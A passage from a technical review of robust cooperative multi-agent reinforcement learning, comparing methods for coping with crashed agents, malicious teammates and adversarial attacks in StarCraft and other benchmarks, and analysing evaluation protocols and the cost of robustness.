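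where $\bar{\mathbf a}'$ contains each agent's highest-valued next action. The derivation assumes that the worst possible outcome is a state from which the team earns nothing more. The target is then the ordinary one with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, for instance, the factor falls to 0.891, which shortens the team's effective planning horizon from about 100 steps to 9. This makes the team value early rewards more, but gives it no particular reason to rely less on any one teammate.

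The set covers a malicious teammate only if it deviates rarely. If an attacker overrides a team member's action with probability at most $\rho$ at each step, the resulting transitions have exactly the form above. A teammate that always follows its own malicious policy can produce outcomes that the planned action never would, and only $\rho=1$ is sure to cover it. At that value, the target reduces to $y=r$ and the team stops planning ahead. Overriding an action can also change the immediate reward, but the set keeps the reward function fixed. Qu and colleagues list Byzantine teammates as a separate kind of robustness.

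Their experiments also changed the environment. Teams learned to heat and cool a building in one climate and were then tested in a different climate and season. The version with a distance limit raised VDN's normalised reward from 0.44 to 0.63, while QMIX's gain, from 0.48 to 0.52, was within the reported errors. In StarCraft with noisy enemy positions, a small $\rho$ raised the win rate, but a large one lowered it.

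### Cost and guarantees compared with attacker-based training

The table gives training time in seconds per epoch from the MIR3 experiments.

| Method | StarCraft with MADDPG | StarCraft with QMIX | Rendezvous with MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| RoM-Q | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.43 |

MIR3 adds 3 to 17 per cent to the training time without a defence. Its advantage over ERNIE is clear in the rendezvous task, but is within the reported errors with MADDPG in StarCraft. The ERNIE paper reports that 50 episodes of a three-agent task took 1.8 seconds with ERNIE, 1.1 with MADDPG and 3.3 with M3DDPG.

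Training with simulated attacks can save computation too. IBAL, also built around mutual information by Lee and colleagues, scores each observation entry once and reuses the scores when the groups change. It uses mutual information to design attacks instead of penalising reactions, so its teams can react fully when nothing is wrong. MIR3's savings also exclude the computation needed to choose $\lambda$, since checking whether a value makes the team robust requires training attackers against the team.

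Attacker-based methods have more relevant guarantees, though these also require strong conditions. If EIR-MAPPO reaches its equilibrium, the team's policy is a best response to the most harmful traitor, given the team's beliefs. ERNIE's theorem covers small observation errors, Qu and colleagues' guarantee covers environments inside their set, and MIR3's theorem, the only one of these three that covers such traitors, doesn't specify how much reward the team would still earn.

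MIR3's results against adaptive attackers are therefore stronger evidence than its theorem. But the experiments didn't include ROMANCE or EIR-MAPPO, so they don't show whether a team trained without attackers can match one that trained against varied attackers or learned to recognise them.

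## Random failures compared with malicious teammates

A robot whose battery dies and a robot under an intruder's control both stop helping their team, but the intruder can also choose when and how to attack. Random failures are easy to simulate because they don't require a trained attacker. If training with random failures also prepared a team for malicious teammates, designers could skip much of the work of training attackers.

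### What an attacker gains by choosing

Suppose an episode has 50 steps and only one of them decides the outcome. A fault that strikes five steps at random has a 5/50, or 10 per cent, chance of hitting the decisive one. An attacker that knows which step matters hits it every time. If the fault also strikes only one randomly chosen member of a team of eight, and only one particular member matters at that step, its chance falls to 1.25 per cent.

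The gap widens when lasting harm requires losing several steps in the same episode. If the team recovers unless it loses all three steps that matter, five random faults do lasting damage about once in 2,000 episodes, or only about 50 times in 100,000 episodes of training.

A teammate that breaks down permanently is also missing at the decisive step, so a traitor can do more damage only through its choice of actions. In some tasks this choice makes no difference. In one variant of Level-Based Foraging, all the agents must load each food item together, so a motionless agent already reduces the reward to zero. The choice matters more in a StarCraft battle, where a traitor can do more harm than a motionless marine by luring its allies away.

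### Training with crashed agents

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, trained QMIX teams with permanent breakdowns. At the start of an episode, each agent crashes with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, and stays crashed until the end. Crashed agents stand still in a small grid world and act at random in StarCraft. A program called the coach sets the crash rate $\alpha$ in one of three ways:

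- It keeps the rate fixed throughout training.
- It starts at zero and raises the rate by the same amount each episode, up to 0.1 in the StarCraft experiments.
- It adapts the rate to the team's performance $e_t$ at the current rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\rho\left(\mathbb{1}[e_t\ge\beta]-\alpha_t\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the performance the team has to reach, and $\rho$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\rho=0.003$ and a crash rate of 0.1, a success raises the rate to 0.1027 and a failure lowers it to 0.0997. The increase is nine times the decrease at this crash rate, so the rate keeps climbing unless the team fails about nine times in ten.

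The adaptive coach also redraws the crashed agents when there are more than $n\alpha$ of them, where $n$ is the team size and $\alpha$ is the crash rate. For eight agents at a rate of 0.1, this limit is 0.8. If the coach rounds it up to one, it rejects the 19 per cent of draws that have two or more crashes.

In the grid world, two agents have 20 steps to touch two buttons. An agent trained with plain QMIX touched the nearer button and then wandered, even when its partner had crashed and the other button was untouched. The coach's agent went on to the second button. It saw only its own position, so it had learned to do this without knowing whether its partner had crashed. If the agents can't block each other, a traitor could do nothing worse here than stand still, so crash training would fully protect against it.

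The StarCraft results are less clear. The table gives the percentage of games won when each agent has a 1 or 10 per cent chance of crashing. The fixed coach used a rate of 0.1.

| Map | QMIX, 1% | Adaptive, 1% | QMIX, 10% | Fixed, 10% | Rising, 10% | Adaptive, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 67.0 | 88.6 | 56.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 79.2 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s5z | 85.3 | 88.0 | 43.6 | 48.1 | 48.0 | 51.7 |
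| 8m_vs_5z | 94.1 | 94.2 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| 8s_vs_3s5z | 88.6 | 93.9 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 66.6 | 71.3 |

The adaptive coach did best on every map, although its lead on the last one is well within the reported error. Its largest gain, on 3s_vs_5z, has little to do with crashes. At a crash rate of 1 per cent, a team of three has no crashed member in 97 per cent of battles, yet the coach raised the win rate by almost 22 points. As the crash rate increased from 1 to 10 per cent, plain QMIX lost 10.1 points and the adaptive team lost 9.4, so the training seems to have taught the team to fight better in general. On 8m_vs_5z, QMIX lost 22.5 points over the same increase and the adaptive team lost 13.1, which is better evidence that the team learned to cope with crashes.

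Recorded battles on 8s_vs_3s5z suggest how crash training can improve general play. Agents trained with plain QMIX learned only to keep attacking, which was enough to win with a full team. After training with the coach, some Stalkers drew the enemy Zealots away while the others focused their fire on the enemy Stalkers.

The comparison between coaches may favour the adaptive one. On 3s_vs_5z, its team performed well above the threshold of 0.65 at a crash rate of 0.1, so the published rule should have raised the crash rate above any the other coaches used. The adaptive coach also needs tuning, since setting $\rho$ to 0.001 or 0.015 instead of 0.003 reduced the win rate at 10 per cent crashes to 65 and 69 per cent respectively, below that of the fixed coach.

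Zhao and colleagues did not test a malicious teammate. Even in their StarCraft tests, a crashed marine acts at random and still shoots at the enemy some of the time, so it does less harm than a traitor that never fires.

### Failures that the team can see

In *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024), agents can fail partway through an episode, after which they cannot move, observe or communicate. Three predators trained with MADDPG, without failures, caught their prey in 87.2 per cent of episodes. When one failed at step 5, the rate fell to 38.2 per cent. In a recorded episode, the other two got close to the prey but then wandered on the spot, and it escaped.

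Their method, AACFT, extends MADDPG and trains with random failures. It marks a failed agent's observation in the critic's input with a number far outside the normal range. This makes the failure easy to detect but can disrupt the rest of the network, so AACFT adds attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each piece of information. If $e_j$ is the critic's summary of agent $j$'s observation and action, agent $i$'s critic gives it the weight

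$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left((W_q e_i)^{T}(W_k e_j)\right)}{\sum_r \exp\left((W_q e_i)^{T}(W_k e_r)\right)}$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices. In a team of three, if the failed agent's score in the exponent is 3 lower than the other two scores, its weight is about 2 per cent.

Each agent's policy also uses attention and can learn to focus on a failed teammate when that is useful. In one task, agent 3 carries resources that agent 2 must recover if agent 3 fails. After the failure, agent 2's policy put all its attention on agent 3's position until agent 2 had recovered the resources, then shifted it back to the prey.

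The second part of the method changes which recorded steps the networks learn from. Steps before a failure look much alike, while those after it vary with who failed and when. AACFT therefore ranks the steps by the size of the network's loss and samples them with probability

$$P(i)\propto\left(\frac{1}{\text{rank}(i)}\right)^{\kappa}$$

With $\kappa=1$, the step with the largest loss is sampled ten times as often as the one ranked tenth. The critics share one ranking and each policy has its own, because a step that is hard for one network may be easy for another. Weights on the updates correct for the uneven sampling.

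In a patrol task where the surviving agents have to start a pursuit after a failure, agents trained with attention alone learned hardly any useful strategy. Adding selective replay raised the reward substantially. For the first 40,000 episodes, selective replay did not clearly favour steps after a failure, but later it sampled them as much as nearly 30 per cent more often than uniform sampling would. Like the adaptive coach, it concentrated on failures once the team had learned the basic task.

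AACFT completed 78.9 per cent of episodes when the failure came at step 5, 77.0 per cent at step 10 and 84.6 per cent at step 25, compared with 84.1 per cent without a failure. Shi and colleagues don't name the task, so these figures may not be directly comparable with MADDPG's 38.2 per cent.

Shi and colleagues compared AACFT on three tasks with M3DDPG, which trains against small harmful changes to teammates' actions. M3DDPG completed fewer episodes in all three, and they conclude that robustness to changed behaviour is not the same as fault tolerance. M3DDPG also lacked an attention mechanism, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from worst-case training.

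AACFT relies on failures being visible. Each agent's observation includes a status for every teammate: normal, out of communication range or failed. A malicious teammate would still have the status "normal", and the training does not teach the other agents to doubt that status.

### Units disabled for a whole battle

Conversely, Lee and colleagues tested whether training against harmful interference prepares a team for a unit that stands still. The table shows win rates in per cent with one randomly chosen unit disabled. The "random actions" team trained with a 30 per cent chance at each step that one member would be forced to take a random action.

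| Map | QMIX | Random actions | ROMANCE | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 5.2 | 12.5 | 55.4 | 37.5 | 93.5 |
| 2s3z | 0.0 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 81.7 |
| 8m | 13.3 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 25.4 | 87.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 80.8 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| MMM | 51.0 | 81.2 | 71.9 | 77.1 | 92.7 |

Training against well-chosen attacks gave little protection against this simple fault. On 8m, WALL won 93.7 per cent of battles against ROMANCE's attackers but only 25.4 per cent with one marine disabled. Averaged over the six maps, IBAL won 80 per cent of battles, compared with 40 per cent for ROMANCE, 38 per cent for WALL and 33 per cent for the team trained on random actions.

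The likely reason is how long the faults last. In ROMANCE's and WALL's training, a victim regains control after a few steps. IBAL's training can take away a member's actions for a whole battle and hide the two parts of the team from each other, which is much closer to losing a unit. With two units disabled on MMM, IBAL still won 58 per cent of battles, against 27 per cent for WALL and 1 per cent for plain QMIX.

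In a recorded battle on 8m, IBAL's weakened marines fell back behind a healthier one, and the survivors then concentrated their fire on one enemy. On MMM, with their own healer disabled, IBAL's units either did the same or attacked the enemy's healer first.

Masking seems important to this result. IBAL won 88.4 per cent of battles on 8m when trained with its usual masking, but only 38.5 per cent when trained with gradient-based noise, which makes small changes that lower an agent's estimated value. On MMM the figures were 88.7 and 77.6 per cent. Lee and colleagues label these figures, like those for random noise, as tests with one unit disabled, but they may come from tests under IBAL's own attack. Noise may leave some information about a teammate readable, which would give the agents less practice at acting without it.

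### How far random attacks go as training

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes a team trained on attacks with random timing, victims and actions. The table shows the team's average win rate (%) over six maps, alongside those of plain QMIX and ROMANCE.

| Training | No attack | Random attack | ROMANCE's attackers | Coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
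| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |

All three attacks disturb the same number of steps, although the coordinated one can change several members' actions at once. Plain QMIX loses 20 points to random attacks and 29 to ROMANCE's attackers, so choosing the moment, victim and action increases the damage by nearly half. Random training cuts the loss from random attacks by half, from the coordinated attack by 40 per cent, and from ROMANCE's attackers by less than a quarter. It therefore also helps against malicious attacks, and it requires no attacker network.

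Random training and ROMANCE are probably about equally good against the coordinated attack, which neither had trained on, even though random training scored higher. Most of its lead comes from the smallest map, 3m, where random training won 57 per cent of battles and ROMANCE won 35 per cent. On the other five maps they averaged 65 and 64 per cent. With VDN, random training was also ahead, by 61.5 to 57.9 per cent, again because of 3m. With QPLEX, the published averages put random training ahead by 53.2 to 50.8 per cent, but ROMANCE's six individual scores average 57.3. In Lee and colleagues' longer training runs, ROMANCE led by 64 to 60 per cent.

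Against its own attackers, ROMANCE led in all of these comparisons, by about 8 to 12 points. Some of that lead comes from familiarity with those attackers, but training with random faults also has a limit that more practice wouldn't remove. Suppose an episode has 50 steps, one of them decisive. Guarding that step lowers the team's score by 2 points, and a fault there lowers it by 10 if the step is unguarded. If random faults hit five steps per episode, guarding saves an average of 1 point, so the best policy is to leave the step unguarded, however long the team trains. The team then loses 10 points in every episode to an attacker who deliberately targets that step.

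Training with random faults on more than ten steps would make guarding worthwhile. A designer can therefore get some of the benefit of training against a learned attacker by simulating more faults than the team is likely to face, as long as the team can still learn the task.

A higher fault rate still wouldn't produce purposeful sabotage. Outside shooting range, a marine can move in four directions or stop. If it chooses among these five actions at random, it walks south ten times in a row about once in ten million attempts. A team trained with random faults would almost never meet a traitor like the one that walked down the map and drew two allies out of the fight.

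## Performance against attackers not seen in training

A team that performs well against the attackers it trained with may have learned to handle only those attackers. A proper test therefore needs attackers that were not used in training, and the result depends heavily on where those attackers come from.

### Four kinds of test attacker

The table lists four kinds of test attacker, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

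| Test attacker | What a good score makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training attackers with new random seeds | The team memorised particular opponents | Weaknesses this kind of attacker cannot exploit |
| Attackers trained against another team | The team shares the other team's weaknesses | Weaknesses peculiar to this team |
| Attackers of another design | The team relies on the training attackers' rules | Designs that nobody has tried |
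| Adaptive attackers | The team has a weakness that is easy to learn | Weaknesses that take better or longer training to find |

ROMANCE's main results come from tests against attackers with new random seeds. Attackers of a different design can be much harder to withstand. For example, WALL's win rate fell from 92 per cent under its own attack to 14 per cent under IBAL's.

Transferred attackers are convenient because one attacker can test many teams, but they can fail for reasons unrelated to a team's robustness. Suppose two agents play 100 rounds and score a point whenever both choose the same action, 0 or 1. One team always alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. An attacker trained against it learns to play 1, 0, 1, 0, and the team scores zero. Another team alternates 1, 0, 1, 0. The same attacker matches its partner in every round, so this team scores 100, although an adaptive attacker would reduce its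 score to zero.

With perfect training and the same budget and information, an adaptive attacker would do at least as much harm as any other. Real training is imperfect, so a transferred attacker sometimes does more harm, which shows that the adaptive attacker missed a weakness. Li, Guo and colleagues ran the tests needed for this comparison by also trying the attackers trained against each method on the other methods' teams.

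### RADAR's shared test suite

For each game, Phan and colleagues tested RADAR and competing methods on the same four sets of ten test cases. In one set, loyal agents from separate training runs replaced half of the team. In the other three, antagonists from separate runs replaced a quarter, half or three-quarters of it. They ran every case 50 times after every ten training episodes, for a total of 2,000 test episodes each time. Such frequent testing shows when further training starts to make a team worse.

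The evaluation divided each score by the number of loyal agents, since cases with fewer antagonists would otherwise have higher totals. It then used the lowest score instead of the average, so that good results in easy cases could not hide a failure. The lowest score probably comes mostly from cases where antagonists make up three-quarters of the team. In a four-agent game, that leaves one loyal agent, so the measure may depend little on how well a team handles a single traitor.

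A shared suite gives every method the same opponents and saves work. Five methods with 20 training runs each produce 100 finished teams per game. Attacking each team separately would take at least 100 new attackers, while the suite needs only 40 groups of test agents.

The test suite contains no adaptive attackers, and its antagonists came from fixed-ratio versions of RADAR. RADAR is therefore tested against attackers much like those it trained with, but with new seeds, while the other methods face an unfamiliar design. Some of RADAR's lead in worst-case performance may come from this familiarity.

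### Attacking every member of the team

Li, Guo and colleagues used adaptive attackers instead. They trained five teams per method from different random seeds, then trained an attacker for every position in every team. A team of $N$ members therefore requires $5N$ attacks per method: 10 in the two-agent matrix game and 20 each in foraging and the marine battle. They trained all the attackers with PPO, so differences between attack algorithms cannot explain differences between the defences. The protocol requires a lot of computation for larger teams or several traitors. A team of ten needs 50 attacks with one traitor and 225 with two.

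An average over all these attacks can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a team of four scores 20 under attack when any marine except marine 3 is the traitor, but only 4 when marine 3 is. The average is 16, but an intruder who can choose which marine to take over will choose marine 3. Reporting the lowest average score across positions would reveal the weakness.

Each of the five seeds produces a different team, and each position in a team faces only one trained attacker, so the attacker gets only one attempt at each target. If a training run has a one-in-five chance of finding a particular weakness, one run misses it 80 per cent of the time, while ten runs would all miss it only 11 per cent of the time.

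The attacker's network may also limit the test. The published settings list a feed-forward network for the test attackers, which would give them no memory of earlier steps. Such an attacker could not easily help the team at first and then betray it, unless its observations showed how far along the episode was. A recurrent attacker would be a harder test for EIR-MAPPO, whose agents judge their teammates by past behaviour.

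During training, Li, Guo and colleagues saved versions of the team that had become more robust to the training adversary without losing cooperative reward. Selecting versions this way tends to inflate the score against that adversary, because some versions do well by luck. Testing the saved team against a newly trained attacker avoids this bias.

It is still unclear how much more damage an attacker could do if it trained for longer than the team had. Li, Guo and colleagues give the test attackers' learning rates but not how long the attackers trained. Neither they nor Phan and colleagues report how the damage changes with the attacker's training time. A designer could train the attacker until the team's reward stops falling, plot that reward against the attacker's training steps, and repeat this from several seeds. If the reward is still falling when the test ends, the final score overstates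 the team's robustness.

### Thirteen kinds of disturbance

Li, Mao and colleagues compared a much wider range of disturbances, most of them milder than a full-time traitor. They used 18 tasks: six with pairs of simulated robot hands, six with swarms of quadrotors, three in traffic control and three in controlling the voltage of power grids. The teams learned by MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO designed for teams whose members differ. Li, Mao and colleagues count 34 configurations of the training settings, each trained with five seeds and tested in 27 ways:

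$$5\times27\times18\times34=82{,}620$$

The total therefore counts tests. By the same count, there were 3,060 trained teams. The study took about 230,000 GPU hours.

One of the 27 tests had no disturbance. The other 26 covered 13 kinds of disturbance, each tested in two ways. The robustness test measured the team's reward while the disturbance continued. The resilience test started a new episode from the state the disturbance had produced, with no further interference.

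| What is disturbed | Forms of disturbance | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, greedy attack, learned attack | All agents or one |
| Actions | Random actions, greedy attack, learned attack | All agents or one |
| Environment | Worst result from 50 sampled variations | The whole team |

The greedy observation attack searches for the small change to an agent's observation that most alters its action probabilities. The greedy action attack picks the action with the lowest Q-value, or the least likely action if the algorithm has no Q-values. Learned attacks are instead trained to cause long-term damage.

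The paper is inconsistent about the strength of its attacks on a single agent's actions. The main text gives the deviating policy a weight of 0.2, so the agent deviates only occasionally, while the appendix has the learned attacker control its victim with probability 1. It is therefore unclear whether the study includes an agent under the attacker's constant control, like those used to test EIR-MAPPO.

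Some of the environmental variations change the task itself, for example by altering the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity. Others change the reward for a collision, which affects a flight's score but not how a finished policy flies. One changes how often the learning algorithm revisits stored experience, which should have no effect on a finished policy.

It is useful to test recovery separately because a team may still perform badly after an attack has ended. Under observation noise, one pair of quadrotors flew close to its goals but kept drifting off them, then reached them precisely once the noise stopped. Another pair coped with extra and larger obstacles but then overshot its goal when it started close by, probably because it had rarely practised from there.

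### Whether robustness carries over

Li, Mao and colleagues tested whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to others by correlating policies' performance under each pair of disturbances. They first rescaled rewards within each task so that tasks with large rewards would not dominate. A high correlation means that policies that do well under one disturbance tend to do well under the other.

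Correlations between disturbances of different kinds (to observations, actions or the environment) were significantly lower than those between disturbances of the same kind. Correlations were also lower between disturbances that affect all agents and those that affect one. Li, Mao and colleagues call these groups "uncorrelated", but their tests show only that the correlations differ, not that they are zero.

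The statistical evidence is probably weaker than the published tests suggest. Their statistics imply 156 correlations in one comparison and 144 in the other, but 13 disturbances form only 78 different pairs, so the tests seem to count most pairs twice. By a rough calculation, if each pair were counted once, the difference between observations, actions and the environment would still be significant, but the difference between one agent and all agents probably would not.

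The three algorithms show a similar split, with MADDPG coping better with disturbed actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO with disturbed observations. MADDPG may have this advantage because it adds exploration noise to its actions throughout training, which gives its agents constant practice with imperfect actions. Li, Mao and colleagues attribute the other two algorithms' advantage to their centralised critics, but MADDPG has centralised critics too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

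The study provides less evidence about teams trained against an adversary, because nearly all of its policies were ordinary. It trained one robust method, ERNIE, but only to check whether better training settings would also help robust training. A low correlation between ordinary policies' scores under the two disturbances does not rule out a defence that protects against both. Suppose three policies score 10, 12 and 14 with disturbed actions, and 12, 10 and 12 with disturbed observations. The correlation is zero. A defence that added 5 to all six scores would help equally in both tests, but the correlation would still be zero. Finding out whether a defence carries over requires training teams with and without it and testing both under each disturbance.

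### Why M3DDPG is weak against one traitor

Li, Mao and colleagues explain M3DDPG's weakness by the difference between one agent deviating and all agents deviating. M3DDPG prepares each agent for small changes in all its teammates' actions at once, whereas a traitor is a single teammate whose actions change a lot. These call for different responses. If four robots carry a table and each lifts slightly less than planned, they can all lift a little harder where they stand. If one lets go, the other three have to move to new positions, and practice with small errors does not teach them to do that.

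Large shifts stop M3DDPG from learning in fully cooperative tasks, so Li, Guo and colleagues used the largest shift that did not reduce cooperative performance, which was 0.01 in StarCraft and 0.1 in the other two games.

The large study supports this explanation only indirectly because it did not train M3DDPG. According to its main text, it also used a strength of 0.1 when disturbing all agents and 0.2 when disturbing one, so it cannot separate the effect of a disturbance's size from the effect of the number of agents disturbed. A version of M3DDPG that made a large change to one randomly chosen teammate at a time would test the explanation more directly.

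### Conflicting claims about noisy observations

The two studies conflict on whether EIR-MAPPO withstands disturbed observations. Li, Guo and colleagues report that it withstands noisy observations, although it was not trained on them. Li, Mao and colleagues cite the same work as an example of policies that withstand disturbed actions but remain vulnerable to disturbed observations. The papers have the same lead author, and the later one does not list EIR-MAPPO among the methods tested.

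The measurements support the earlier claim. Li, Guo and colleagues made deliberately harmful changes of up to 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 to one team member's observations. In foraging and StarCraft, EIR-MAPPO and the version given the true types had the highest rewards in almost all tests, which also covered random teammates and transferred attackers. They found that RMAAC, which trains on noisy observations, withstood the noise but failed when a teammate's actions changed. The later study most likely reversed this result when citing it.

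This pattern makes sense because noise in one member's observations can harm the team only by changing that member's actions. A traitor could take the same harmful actions, so a team prepared for the worst traitor should usually cope with a teammate whose observations are noisy. Training against limited noise does not necessarily prepare a team for a traitor, because such noise can push a policy only towards actions it would take in similar situations, while a traitor can take any action.

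Both claims could still be true if they concern different amounts of noise. When noise affects every agent, several may act wrongly at once, but EIR-MAPPO trains with at most one traitor. Its belief network would also have to assess teammates from corrupted observations. Li, Guo and colleagues disturbed only one agent at a time, so their results do not show how EIR-MAPPO would perform if every agent's observations were noisy.

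### Failures without an attacker

Changing the attacker is not the only way to make a test harder. The starting position matters too. To find positions from which undisturbed agents fail, Gross and colleagues measure the Q-value gap by adding up the differences between the agents' highest Q-values:

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\left|\max_{a}Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_{a}Q_j(o_j,a)\right|$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes in state $s$. If three agents' highest values are 100, 95 and 20, the total is $5+75+80=160$. The first 25 episodes set a threshold that about one starting position in ten should exceed. After that, the method runs an episode only if its starting position is above the threshold. Checking a position takes one calculation per agent, so the method rejects most candidates without simulating them.

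Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was roughly within the lowest 5 per cent of rewards from random starting positions. They also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting positions that gave the lowest rewards. The table shows the percentage of simulated episodes that failed in four of their tests.

| Task | Agents' networks | Random positions | Genetic search | Genetic search with Q-value gap |
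|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | Separate | 5.0 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Covering four landmarks | Shared | 5.0 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Covering three landmarks | Shared | 5.0 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Knight and wizard against zombies | Shared | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

In Speaker-Listener, using the gap more than doubled the rate at which genetic search found failures. With the gap, the search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250. But with three landmarks, the gap removed most of the benefit of genetic search. In the zombie game, the starting positions explain only 0.4 per cent of the variation in reward, so no way of choosing them could help much. The gap was less reliable for partly trained teams, whose value estimates are still poor.

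The method does not transfer directly to most of the defences against traitors. MAPPO's agents usually share one critic, so there are no separate estimates to compare. VDN's individual values only have to add up to the team's value, so large differences between them can be normal.

The results still matter for attack tests because a difficult starting position can make an attacker look more harmful than it is. If a team wins 95 per cent of battles from ordinary positions, 60 per cent from difficult ones, and 45 per cent from difficult ones when an attacker is also present, the attacker accounts for only 15 of the 50 percentage points lost. Researchers need to run the same starting positions with and without the attacker to measure its effect.

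## What robustness costs when every teammate is loyal

Most teams will rarely have an adversarial teammate, so a defence that even slightly lowers performance with loyal teammates may lose more than it saves. An agent trained to expect a hostile partner may avoid any plan that depends on a partner. It also gets less practice with a fully loyal team, and practically none under RADAR's published rule.

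Part of the agent's training also prepares it for threats it will seldom face. If it can't tell a loyal teammate from a traitor, it needs a single response that works tolerably with either. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that a policy optimised under the prior alone may not balance these conflicting demands well.

### When caution breaks a joint plan

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study the problem in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters choose their prey separately. In one version, each earns 5 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare earns 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 5. Hunting the stag pays on average only if the partner does so with probability of at least

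$$p^*=\frac{r_h-r_s}{r_c-r_s}=\frac{2-(-5)}{5-(-5)}=0.7$$

where $r_c$, $r_h$ and $r_s$ are the payoffs for a joint stag hunt, a hare and a lone stag hunt. A worst-case player ignores this probability and always hunts the hare, so two such players earn 2 each instead of 5.

Milder caution also makes cooperation harder. Suppose a hunter subtracts half a standard deviation from the average payoff of each choice. The hare's payoff never varies, so the deduction affects only the stag. The hunter now chooses the stag only if the partner will hunt it with a probability of at least 0.87. Ganguly and colleagues prove that this kind of risk aversion always raises the threshold, but their approximate formula understates the increase because it divides it by the payoff spread.

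In other games, caution makes agents contribute more. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) proves that risk aversion can encourage collaboration in one class of games and reduce free-riding in another, where effort has a private cost. In its experiments, agents trained with ordinary independent PPO consistently learned to leave work to their partners. Risk-averse training stopped this and improved performance with new partners.

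The following example shows why the effect can be positive or negative. Two agents each receive 10 if a job is finished, and an agent that works on it loses 3. The table gives an agent's average payoff for working and for staying idle.

| Job | Expects partner to work 80% of the time | Expects partner to work 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One worker is enough | Work 7, idle 8 | Work 7, idle 2.5 |
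| Both must work | Work 5, idle 0 | Work −0.5, idle 0 |

A pessimistic agent does a job itself if it can, and abandons a job that needs the whole team. When every teammate is loyal, robust training should therefore lower performance most in tasks that need every member's contribution, and may even improve it where members can replace one another.

### Win rates without an attack

The StarCraft experiments in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* allow a direct comparison, because they tested the same kinds of team with and without attacks. From these results one can calculate how common attacks must be before a defence pays. Let $c$ be the win rate that a defence gives up when nobody attacks, and $g$ the win rate it gains under attack. The defence raises the overall win rate when the share of battles under attack exceeds

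$$p=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For training against one attacker (RARL), $c=98.7-92.5=6.2$ and $g=52.5-39.4=13.1$, so the break-even share $p$ is 0.32. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over six maps, with the published spread over five seeds. The last two columns give the break-even share for the coordinated Wolfpack attack and for ROMANCE's attackers.

| Training | No attack | Coordinated attack | Break-even, coordinated | Break-even, ROMANCE's attackers |
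|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 39.4 | – | – |
| RARL | 92.5 ± 5.4 | 52.5 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| RAP | 94.7 ± 2.6 | 58.5 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 ± 2.1 | 59.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| WALL | 99.4 ± 0.5 | 93.4 | 0 | 0 |

A team trained against a single attacker wins fewer battles than an undefended one unless attackers disrupt about a third of all battles. A team trained with ROMANCE wins more than an undefended one if attackers disrupt more than about one battle in 13. WALL's teams won more often under attack and slightly more often without one, so they have an advantage at any attack rate. RARL did no better than plain QMIX under random attacks, so it would not increase wins however often those attacks occurred.

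This calculation treats every defeat as equally bad. If a defeat under attack did ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, RARL's break-even share would fall from 0.32 to about 0.05.

The averages also depend on a few bad runs. On the map 1c3s5z, RARL won an average of 84.0 per cent of battles, with a spread of 33.7. Four runs at about 99 per cent and one at about 24 would produce those figures. The same map accounts for nearly two-thirds of RAP's loss. If we take the published spreads as given, a range of two standard errors on either side of the nominal loss gives a break-even share of 0 to 0.16 for ROMANCE and 0.09 to 0.46 for RARL. It is therefore uncertain whether ROMANCE has any nominal loss.

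With VDN in place of QMIX, only RARL had a lower average win rate than the undefended team, at 94.7 per cent against 95.6. But plain VDN won only 83.5 per cent of games on 1c3s5z. On the other five maps it averaged 98.0 per cent, slightly more than ROMANCE's 97.4 and RAP's 97.1. Plain VDN's poor result on that one map is largely why the other defences appear not to lower the win rate.

WALL's small advantage without an attack may not come from its particular adversary. QMIX teams trained against random attacks won 99.3 per cent of battles without an attack, and WALL won 99.4 per cent. Plain QMIX reduces its random exploration to 5 per cent early in training, so either kind of attack may help simply by exposing the team to more varied situations.

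### Why easy battles hide the cost

Plain QMIX won at least 97.6 per cent of undisturbed battles on every map. Battles this easy can hardly show whether robust training weakens a team, because a team can fight noticeably worse and still win. Suppose the margin of victory follows a bell curve, and robust training lowers the average margin by half a standard deviation. A win rate of 99 per cent would then fall only to 96.6 per cent, but a win rate of 50 per cent would fall to 31 per cent. Counting surviving units, or using maps that the baseline wins about half the time, would show the decline more clearly.

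The training schedule also favours the defences, because every team started from a QMIX model that had already trained for a million steps without attacks. The comparison therefore measures whether teams forget how to cooperate, but not whether they could have learned to cooperate under attack.

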